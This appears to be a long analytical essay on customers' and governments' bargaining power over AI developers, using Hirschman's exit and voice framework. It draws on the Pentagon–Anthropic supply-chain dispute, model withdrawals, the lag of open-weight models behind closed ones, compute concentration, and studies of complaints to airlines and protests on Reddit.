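Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on March 26 and decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor on August 27. The law she considered concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin found no good reason to think Anthropic would do so, and held that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

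The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington considered a broader 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority took the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing limits on how customers use its product.

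On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The full court had not decided by November 20, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. On that date, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

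### Whether the Pentagon could leave

Hegseth had other suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described military contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic was the only company among its peers approved for classified military systems until shortly before the break. The Pentagon therefore had a choice of suppliers for its most sensitive work only if it could wait.

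The Pentagon needed about seven months to move most of its classified AI work off Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief said on September 10 that 90% of the work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) put the expected end of the move a few weeks later. These figures are useful because few governments have tested their ability to change supplier on this scale, but they come from officials with a reason to make the move look easy. They don't show what the move cost, how well the replacements worked, or whether the last 10% was the hardest to move, as it may have been.

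Other agencies seemed less willing to do without Anthropic. In April the company announced that it would provide a new model, Mythos, for defending computer systems. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June agencies were clamoring for new AI tools and for guidance on using Mythos. The government could replace Claude in its existing classified work, but it had no equally attractive substitute for Anthropic's newest model. E, the share of a loss that a customer recovers by leaving, therefore has to be estimated separately for each use.

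Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon's direct business. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion. In the exit, voice and loyalty game, an organization with so little to lose ignores the customer's demand, and the customer leaves. If the Pentagon had been an ordinary customer, the dispute would probably have ended when it left.

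### What a state can do to a supplier that refuses

The Pentagon used a rarely invoked security law when it could have wound down its contracts with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing rules, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointed out. Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic also pushed other customers to leave. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

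A developer that expects such a punishment has to consider how likely it is to last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the two restrictions was worth $1 billion to Anthropic, that losing the agreement would cost it $0.2 billion, and that the full punishment would cost another $3 billion. Anthropic should then refuse if it thinks the chance of the punishment lasting is below about 27%. The new customers who came to Claude after the refusal would raise that threshold. A court can therefore protect a developer's freedom to refuse even before it rules, because the possibility that it will block the punishment makes refusal less risky.

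Using the Defense Production Act would instead have prevented Anthropic from refusing to sell. Lin pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. A state that threatens to force a supplier to sell also reveals that it needs that supplier.

The judges disagreed about what had provoked the punishment. Lin blamed Anthropic's public criticism. The military had worked with Anthropic under the same two restrictions for two years, nobody there had called it a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the measures came a day after Amodei's public statement. If she is right, voice brought the punishment, and a developer that refuses a government quietly may be safe. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a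 contract term. The government likewise told Lin that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing in public. If that is right, refusing quietly would not protect a developer.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) gave a reasonable account of the Pentagon's worry, arguing that a military can't plan with confidence when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it. Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the military has it, but the majority replied that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic decides how to train them. Every developer has that control over its new versions, however, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The worry is a better argument for testing each version and keeping several suppliers than for singling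 out one company.

Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The label may therefore affect OpenAI, Google and xAI more than Anthropic, and its effect on them may be harder to see because a developer that gives in early leaves no public dispute to study. Changes in what military contracts allow would be better evidence of this effect than the number of developers the Pentagon punishes.

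A change of president might also alter the balance. Clark and colleagues distinguish a government, which holds power at a particular time, from the state. They would call the state dependent on a group only if every government that might plausibly take office depended on it. A later administration might accept Anthropic's restrictions. But if the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law survives, every later defense secretary will have the same power to punish.

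### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Customers lost a supplier even though neither side had chosen to leave the other. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, argues that the government in practice licenses new models, although an executive order of the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

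A customer that can change suppliers in three months can bargain effectively over next year's price, but may be helpless if its model disappears overnight. Suppose a government department would lose $2 million for each day without a model, so a 19-day interruption would cost it $38 million. A tested substitute that costs $5 million a year to keep ready is worth having if the yearly chance of such an interruption is above about 13%. The substitute also gives the department a credible threat of exit in ordinary disputes with the supplier, which may justify the expense at lower odds.

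Complaining to Anthropic could not have brought the models back while the order stood. Complaints could help only if they reached the officials who had imposed the order, and a foreign customer has little influence over those officials.

### Governments that rely on American models

A foreign ministry that uses Claude or ChatGPT depends on the US government as well as the developer. If the ministry is a large customer, it may be able to negotiate the price or where the developer stores the ministry's data. But no developer can promise that the US government will never interrupt the service.

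Developers also withdraw on their own initiative. OpenAI started blocking access to its models from China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control in September 2025. Chinese customers were well placed to cope because China has more domestic developers than most countries. When OpenAI announced the block, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese suppliers quickly offered its customers discounts and help with switching.

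The main alternatives remove different kinds of dependence.

| Alternative | What the government escapes | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A second American developer | One company's decisions | Washington's export controls |
| A domestic developer's model | A foreign order to withdraw the model | Imported chips, and the developer's survival |
| An open-weight model on its own computers | Any developer's permission to keep running the model | Imported chips, skilled staff, and someone to publish better versions |
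| A service hosted by a Chinese company | American control over the service | The Chinese company and the Chinese government |

An open-weight model gives a ministry the best protection against a developer's sudden withdrawal, because the ministry can keep using weights it already holds. It may have to accept a less capable model. Where the model came from matters less for continuity, but the ministry would still need to check it for hidden biases or security flaws.

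Several governments have moved in these directions. In late 2025, AI Singapore, a national research program, based a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Earlier versions were based on models from Meta and Google. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The EU's AI Act does not cover defense, as Constantin noted, so any limits on how the French military uses the models would have to come from the contract or other laws.

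South Korea has been paying companies to develop national models. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, a leading Korean internet company, from the program because Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The decision illustrates how hard it is to establish that a model is domestic, since a country could announce a national model and still depend on a foreign developer for the parts it finds hardest to build.

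None of these decisions shows that a government has stopped using American models for its most demanding work. France added a domestic supplier, and Singapore replaced one foreign open-weight model with another. Announcements about national AI, like other public threats to leave, are poor evidence that a government could leave. A canceled contract or a falling share of work done on American models would be stronger evidence.

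The Pentagon's seven months give a rough idea of how long a government needs to switch models. The Pentagon had an enormous budget and contracts with three other American developers, so a smaller government moving sensitive work to a domestic model might need longer. A government that uses AI mostly to draft letters and summarize documents could probably switch much faster. A ministry can find out by running its real work on the substitute for a week and recording which tasks fail and how many extra staff it needs to finish them.

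## Whether exit options shrink as capability concentrates

A substitute that passes a ministry's test this year may fail it next year if the best model improves faster and the ministry comes to rely on the improvement. Many people fear this will happen to most users of AI. If capability concentrates, meaning that fewer holders have systems close to the best available, anyone who wants to leave one of them will have fewer alternatives. Counting developers can't show whether this is happening, because two users of the same model may have very different alternatives.

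### What a wider gap does to a threat to leave

It is easiest to start with one customer and one task, and to compare the best model with the next best from an independent supplier. Suppose the first supplier raises its price by B a year. The share of that loss which the customer recovers by leaving is

E = 1 − (g + s)/B

where g is how much less the second model is worth to the customer each year, at the prices before the rise, and s is the switching cost, spread over the years the customer expects to stay with the new supplier. The threat to leave is credible only if g and s together come to less than B.

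In an example with invented numbers, an insurer uses a model to process claims, and moving to another supplier would cost it $1.5 million, or $500,000 a year over three years. The savings are each model's value to the insurer minus its old price.

| Per year | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Savings with the best model | $10 million | $13 million |
| Savings with the next best | $9.5 million | $11 million |
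| Gap in value, g | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Switching cost, s | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Price rise, B | $2 million | $2 million |
| E | 0.5 | −0.25 |

In the first year the insurer can recover half of the price rise by leaving, so the supplier has to take its complaint seriously. In the second year its threat to leave is no longer credible, and the most the supplier could take without losing the insurer has risen from $1 million a year to $2.5 million. But the rival's model is now better than the leader's was a year earlier, and the insurer saves $11 million even after paying the higher price, up from $10 million. Customers can therefore become better off while losing bargaining power.

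### The same gap for different tasks

Overall rankings are a poor guide to g. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines many tests of AI models into one index. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on that index. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 a task and Fable 5 $2.75, so anyone who values the better answer at less than $1.81 extra would do better with Kimi K3.

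Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of tax work with a very strict pass mark. Kimi K3 passed none of its attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, passed 9.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%, though it had tied with Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index. The strict mark exaggerates the differences because it counts a near miss as a failure. No firm could leave any of these models to work alone, so how much the gap matters depends on how much time each model saves the person who corrects its work.

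Most people ask much less of AI. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reported the group's own poll, in which 58% of American AI users had used AI to look up information in the past week and only 18% had used it for technical tasks. Someone who wants a recipe may not notice a gap that matters a great deal to a programmer. An assessor can use an index to choose which alternatives to try, but should estimate g from the customer's own work.

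### Counting the developers near the top

The number of developers near the frontier depends on what counts as near. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI 53 points each and Meta's best 48, which puts two developers within one point of the top and three within five. Widening the margin to 11 points adds at least two more, the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Google ranked seventh earlier that month but has since released its Gemini 4 models, so the September rankings are already out of date.

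In late November, Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) showed Anthropic and OpenAI level again, on a different scale, and called the frontier a "two-horse race". But neither has stayed far ahead for long. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year from March 2023, but the second-longest lead lasted just over three months.

Short leads protect customers less than they seem to. The insurer in the example would spend $6 million a year if it changed supplier every three months to follow the leader, so it would usually do better to wait for its own supplier to catch up. Still, when leads are short, a supplier who exploits a temporary advantage will probably soon face a rival with something similar.

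### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from the roughly three months it found in October 2025. The lag can be longer for particular tasks. As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in understanding how to assemble furniture from photographs. The UK's AI institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

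*How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions may end up in the training data, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a customer's work.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the open model is. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, a level that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that the best closed model had by then reached 60. Epoch AI's four-month lag amounted to about eight points on its own index, or two points a month. If progress doubled in speed, the gap would grow to about 16 points even if the lag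 stayed at four months.

Trends in the lag between open and closed models are hard to extrapolate. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) drew a line through the lags on one index that reached zero around December 3. The post was partly a joke, and it warned that a single benchmark might mislead. Open models were still behind after that date.

### What falling prices do for exit

Once a model reaches a given level of capability, that level quickly gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100,000 this year would cost about $7,700 next year. The cost falls by 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for something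 nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Estimates of how fast the cost falls vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost fell about 25-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only threefold on another. These figures cover the cost of passing tests, and the cost of finished work may fall more slowly because someone still has to check it.

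Falling prices make leaving easier only if other suppliers offer the same capability. In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 725-fold in under 18 months. OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one, so a customer could have received the whole saving without having another supplier to switch to. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argued for this reason that open models threaten the leading developers less than people think. An assessor should ask what both the cheapest and the second-cheapest independent suppliers charge for a fixed level of capability.

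### What market shares reveal

In 1945, long before he wrote about exit, Hirschman devised a measure of how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Economists now use a similar measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000.

ChatGPT's share of app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%, according to figures reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration for these three apps therefore fell from about 5,000 to about 2,900, and the smaller apps could add only about 200 to either number. The market became much less concentrated, but it was still above 1,800,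 the level above which US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated.

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives newer shares, but measures them by website visits. In October ChatGPT had 56.6%, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, for an index of about 3,950. This doesn't show that concentration has risen again since January, because people who use a chatbot's app may never visit its website.

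Market shares also show only what people chose, and those people may have had good alternatives. If every ChatGPT user could move to Gemini in a minute, OpenAI would have reason to treat them well even with 90% of the market. But three developers with a third of the market each could treat their customers badly if switching were slow and expensive.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

People can have more products to choose from and still lose access to the best systems. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a research system from May 2026, as unreleased. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were available only to a limited group of customers at first.

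Public rankings may understate a developer's lead because the developer can use a model internally before releasing it. If a developer uses a new model for three months before selling it, and open-weight models trail released ones by four months, someone who relies on open models is seven months behind the developer's own staff. The developer might have good reasons for the delay, such as testing whether the model is dangerous, but the delay still widens the gap.

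Selective release also makes complaining riskier. A hospital with early access to a model no rival can match loses that access if it leaves, and may fear losing it if it criticizes the developer. When a privileged customer praises a developer, an assessor should check who decides whether the customer keeps its access. To estimate how long developers keep models to themselves, an assessor can compare the date when a developer first reports results from a model with the date when ordinary customers can buy it. The estimate will be too short if the developer used the model before reporting any results.

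### Rivals with the same suppliers

A customer that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may still have its work run in the same company's data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that both developers own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which trains the rival Grok models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes an agreement to rent all of SpaceX's first large data center in Memphis and part of its second. A rival that rents its computers to the leader has less computing capacity to serve customers who want to leave the leader, unless it builds more, as SpaceX is doing.

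Shared suppliers matter most when a customer wants protection from an interruption. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of failing a customer in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1%. If a shared dependency, such as a cloud company or a government's permission to operate, accounts for six of those ten percentage points, the chance that both fail is about 6%. The customer may still be able to use the second developer to bargain over price.

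Ownership of AI computing capacity has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among these owners, together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the capacity operating at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offered this as a naive illustration, and the two companies would probably run short of money or chips before then.

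Contracts for future computing look far more concentrated. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. The 89% overstates their lead because it counts some deals at their maximum value and leaves out data centers that Google and Meta build for themselves. The tally is more useful for finding suppliers the two developers share, such as Amazon, which has $248 billion of contracts with them.

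### Why exit may shrink

Staying at the frontier is becoming very expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Few companies can raise that much money. Epoch AI calculated in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Chinese developers also have trouble getting chips. Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

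Poorer developers could catch up if they were much more inventive, but Epoch AI doubted that they are. Most experiments need a lot of computing power, and richer companies can pay more for the best researchers. They can also copy the methods that poorer rivals publish.

Leading developers may pull further ahead once AI does much of the research. A developer with more computing power and better models can run more automated researchers, whose discoveries improve the next model. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that this advantage was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to become more important within a few years. If it does, the gap in capability could widen even while the gap in computing power stays the same.

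Withholding models would strengthen this effect. Rivals often train their own systems on a leading model's answers, a method loosely called distillation, which helps them catch up. If a developer kept its best model for its own research, customers couldn't use it and rivals couldn't distill it.

### Why it may not

Competitors have copied breakthroughs quickly. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, some with far less computing power.

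Distillation further reduces the computing needed to copy a model. Epoch AI guessed that the reduction could be several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A fourfold reduction would make a tenfold computing disadvantage equivalent to a 2.5-fold one. Developers can try to block distillation, but it is hard to prevent completely. Fast Company Middle East describes an alleged attempt to extract Gemini's methods with more than 100,000 prompts, and quotes the AI policy researcher Shayne Longpre, who thinks the leaders' "moat is shrinking".

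Open models have also begun to do work that customers pay a lot for. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding and agentic tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. The ability to do such work is better evidence of a real alternative than a high benchmark score, although a capable model may still be worth much less than the best one.

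The supply of new open models depends on companies that may change their minds. Meta championed open models in 2024 and later moved toward closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu moved from closed models toward open ones after DeepSeek's success.

The two cases partly concern different customers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make tasks very cheap once they can do them. A charity that translates leaflets should therefore find it easier each year to leave its supplier. A software company whose competitors all use the newest model may find it harder, because last year's capability is no longer good enough. The evidence up to December 2026 fits this difference between customers better than it fits a general loss of exit options.

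### Evidence that would separate the two cases

Both sides expect the leaders to spend more on computing, so higher spending isn't evidence for either side. They disagree about whether that spending will prevent others from catching up.

| Indicator | Exit is shrinking if | Exit is holding up if |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best model and the next independent one, on private tests | It grows in points for a year or more | New rivals keep closing it within months |
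| Delay between a holder's first use of a model and general sale | It lengthens, and rivals fall further behind | It stays short, or rivals catch up anyway |
| Price of a newly reached capability | One supplier keeps it high | Several suppliers undercut one another |
| Customers' trials of a second supplier | More of them fail on important work | More of them pass at a bearable cost |

The first two indicators deserve the most weight because they would change early. A customer can adapt to a high price for a year, but by the time trials start to fail, the alternatives may already be gone. A single remarkable release isn't enough to establish a trend, since each new model opens a gap for a while, and neither is one month in which an open model ties with the leader on a public index.

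### A holder that needs fewer customers

Good alternatives give a customer power only while the developer needs the customer's business, as the leading developers do now. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August.

That could change if a developer found a better use for its computers. Suppose it earns $3 an hour by using a chip to serve a customer, and could get $2 worth of progress an hour by using it for its own research. Losing the customer then costs it $1 an hour. If automated research became worth $4 an hour, the developer would gain by turning the customer away. L, the value of keeping the customer relative to the disputed benefit, would fall below zero, however good the customer's alternatives were. Staff and taxpayers could lose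 influence in a similar way if AI replaced their work.

A fall in the share of computing that a developer uses to serve customers is therefore a useful warning sign, but an ambiguous one by itself, because the developer may be investing in a better product to sell them. It would be more worrying if the developer also rationed its best models or stopped competing for customers it could afford to serve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more of its computing for research than for customers in 2024 but divided it roughly equally in 2025, so by this measure customers became more important to it.

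## Whether voice can stand in for exit

Customers' threats to leave would not work if a developer no longer needed them or if they had no good alternative. They could still complain, organize, sue and vote, but scholars who have built on Hirschman's ideas disagree about whether anyone would have to respond.

Clark and colleagues think voice can't stand in for exit, because in their game-theoretic model an organization ignores members who it knows would stay. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa replies that people who can't leave are the most likely to organize, and that governments respond when they do. On his account, organizations are responsive when leaving is very easy or almost impossible, and least responsive in between.

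### How being trapped can start a protest

Clark and colleagues set the collective action problem aside, and Gehlbach assumed that members organize whenever they would gain from it. Schoppa objects that organizing is central to politics, and that people organize partly because they have no exit.

He has in mind a protest that succeeds with little harm to the protesters if many people join, but hurts them if few do. Each person's choice then depends on how many others she expects to join, so a small change can have a large effect, which social scientists call tipping. Suppose a town has 100 residents. Ten will protest whatever happens, 20 will join once they see 15 people in the street, and 70 will join once they see 30. At first, only the ten protest. Then the price of water rises fivefold, and five of the 20 become angry enough to go out without waiting. That makes 15 protesters, so the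 other 15 in that group join, and once there are 30, the remaining 70 join too.

Schoppa takes the example of water prices from Luis Medina, a scholar of collective action, who imagined a dictator wondering whether he could safely raise the price that much. People can't stop drinking water or buy it more cheaply elsewhere, so the increase affects all of them at once. If five of the 15 people who started the protest could have moved away, the protest would have stopped at ten people again. Schoppa notes that protests have often followed increases in the price of gasoline, which many people also can't do without.

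People often join a protest because someone they know asks them to, and they get to know one another by staying in the same neighborhoods, workplaces and clubs for years. Where people come and go easily, these social ties are weaker.

A government may give way long before protesters could overthrow it, because it doesn't know how much people will bear. It can double the price of water, then back down at the first signs of organizing. Schoppa cites a study of agricultural societies that found rulers were more likely to set up councils where they had trouble judging how much tax farmers could pay, for instance because the soil varied from place to place. The rulers wanted to keep collecting taxes, so they had reason not to ruin the farmers. Clark and colleagues' game excludes this kind of voice because it assumes that the organization already knows everything and gains whatever the member loses.

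### The trouble with a little choice

Schoppa expects many people to do nothing when leaving is possible but hard. They would lose more by leaving than they have lost already, but they are not desperate enough to organize. Hirschman's original scheme has no such middle range because it leaves out the people Barry described, who stay and say nothing.

If this is right, adding a few alternatives can make an organization less responsive. Schoppa is arguing against the political theorist Mark Warren, who wants governments to give every citizen a choice of schools, doctors and other services. Schoppa replies that most schools and hospitals serve a small area, so families may end up choosing among a few mediocre ones, none of which is much affected by losing a single family.

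Warren's case also contains a good objection to Schoppa. When there is no exit, people with little money, education or spare time usually fall silent, and the well organized get heard. The unpaid Russian workers in Gehlbach's example had few other employers, yet few organized. Schoppa's examples are mostly of trapped people who did protest, and he drew his curve from theory instead of measuring it. He calls for experiments and field studies covering the whole range of exit costs.

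Part of the dispute is about definitions, since Clark and colleagues treat voters' desertion of a governing party as exit, while Schoppa counts their organizing as voice. He also concedes that, with full information and a fixed sum to divide, an organized group gets its way by threatening to withhold its support. So it matters a great deal whether people who can't leave still have something to withhold. People with nowhere else to live can still overthrow a dictator, but a developer has less to fear from users who are stuck, because they keep paying while they complain.

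Schoppa's curve is especially worrying for AI customers, because so many have an alternative that is worse but bearable. Most have never met another customer of the same developer. Customers protested when GPT-4o was suddenly removed, but a gradual decline in how a developer treats them may never produce the shock that gets people to act together.

### What airlines did with complaints

Airlines provide some of the best evidence on whether customers complain more, and get more attention, when they have fewer alternatives. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) collected nearly 4 million tweets to or about seven US airlines, posted between August 2012 and July 2014, and matched about a third of them to the writer's home city. For each city, they compared the number of daily tweets about an airline with the number of its flights there that left more than 15 minutes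 late or were cancelled. Since they compared each airline's bad days with its own good days in the same city, their result doesn't simply reflect which airlines people dislike.

People tweeted more on days with worse delays, especially about dominant airlines. When delays were one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number typically varies) worse than usual, tweets rose by about 0.07 standard deviations if the airline ran less than 30% of the city's flights, 0.12 if it ran 30% to 50%, and 0.16 if it ran more than half. These effects are all small, but the last is more than twice the first. The version published in 2021 as *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* also found a stronger response where an airline ran a large share of the flights.

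The airlines publicly answered about 21% of the tweets. They were more likely to answer customers who lived where the airline ran over 30% of flights, and customers who mentioned its frequent-flier program. Having more followers made no consistent difference, except that people in the top 1% by followers were much more likely to get a reply. Apart from these celebrities, the airlines seem to have paid attention to the customers they most wanted to keep.

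Gans and colleagues explain this with a model of an informal promise. An airline can't write a contract that covers every kind of bad service, but it can let customers expect something in return for a justified complaint. It will keep that promise only if the customer's future business is worth more than the compensation, and she will leave if it doesn't. The promise works when

c ≤ k ≤ δm / (1 − δ(1 − f))

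where c is what it costs her to complain, k is the compensation, m is the airline's profit on each trip before compensation, f is the chance that a trip goes wrong, and δ is what a dollar earned on her next trip is worth to the airline today. Suppose that f is 10%, δ is 0.9 and complaining costs her $10 in time and trouble.

| Profit per trip, m | Most the airline would pay to keep her | Result |
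|---|---|---|
| $20 | About $95 | She complains, and the airline can afford a generous promise |
| $6 | About $28 | She complains, but can expect less |
| $2 | About $9.50 | No promise would cover the cost of complaining, so she says nothing |

For example, if the airline earns a profit of $20 a trip, a promise of $50 costs it an average of $5 a trip and leaves it $15. Her future trips are then worth $135 to the airline today, so it pays the $50. Competition lowers profits, so in the model passengers complain more, and get better answers, where one airline dominates.

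The prediction can fail when there is only one airline, because the airline knows that a customer who leaves angry will have to come back. The model therefore suits markets with a few sellers, which is roughly where Schoppa expects the least response. Both accounts can be right, because an airline can compensate one passenger at a time, while Schoppa is writing about policies that a government has to change for everybody.

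Customers in the airline study could still leave, at least in the model, so the study doesn't show that voice works without exit. Dominance helped them because it made each one more profitable. In the terms of Clark and colleagues' game, L was high and E was still above 0. A business that buys from a highly profitable AI developer and could move to a rival is in much the same position, but the result doesn't apply to a business that couldn't move.

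Amalia Miller, an economist who discussed the study at a conference, raised other doubts in *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty* (2016). Airlines had encouraged passengers to use Twitter to rebook after a delay, so some of the tweets may have been requests for service rather than attempts to change anything. Cities that one airline dominates may also have younger or better-educated residents who tweet more. Above all, Miller asked whether the complaints had improved the airlines. The study measured replies, and an airline can reply politely without making its flights more punctual.

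### What a complaint needs when nobody can leave

If people who complain can't punish an organization by leaving, it will usually give in to them only if someone else can punish it for ignoring them. Suppose a practice earns a developer $10 million and a regulator can fine it $50 million for continuing. The developer should stop if it thinks the chance of a fine is above 20%. If the chance is only 5% because the only evidence is on the developer's own servers, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

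For voice to stand in for exit, four conditions must usually hold. Somebody must have the power to compel an answer, or the developer has no penalty to fear. The complainants need information that the developer doesn't control, or a penalty remains unlikely. They need to be organized, because a case can cost far more than any one of them has lost. If 100,000 users lose $40 each, they have lost $4 million together, but none of them would spend $500,000 on a lawsuit alone. They also need protection from reprisal, or the people who know most will keep quiet. The main exception is a fault that the developer hadn't noticed.

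Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, use democratic theory to reach a similar list. They say the public needs the capacity to organize, independent information, and a separation of powers, by which they mean several partly independent bodies that check one another. They treat protection as part of the separation of powers, because an internal auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss at will is a weak check.

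Two revolts at Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, show why protection matters. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) recounts how the volunteers who moderate the forums acted together in 2015 and brought down the chief executive. In 2023 moderators made their forums private to protest new charges for software that connects to the site. This time, Cohen and Suzor report, Reddit removed protesting moderators from their roles. The moderators were organized both times, but the company could remove them whenever it chose.

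Frey and Schneider distinguish "affective" voice, such as a debate, which tries to persuade, from "effective" voice, such as a vote, which has a binding result under rules that everyone can see. They don't think either is always better, but they find that online platforms offer a great deal of affective voice and very little effective voice. The same seems true of the channels people have used, or might use, to influence AI.

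| Channel | Organized group | Independent information | Protection | Power to compel | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public vote on Claude's principles, 2023 | No | No | Little needed | None | One principle for a later model |
| OpenAI's survey on model behavior, 2025 | No | No | Little needed | None | Rules that OpenAI chose to amend |
| Facebook's user votes, 2009–2012 | Partly | Partly | Little needed | Only if 30% of users voted | No binding result |
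| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | No, it mostly hears single cases | Partly | Partly | Over single cases | Decisions on posts, and some policies |
| Campaign against Australia's robodebt scheme | Yes | Yes, in time | Partly | Courts and a royal commission | The scheme ended and the state repaid people |

### Asking the public how a model should behave

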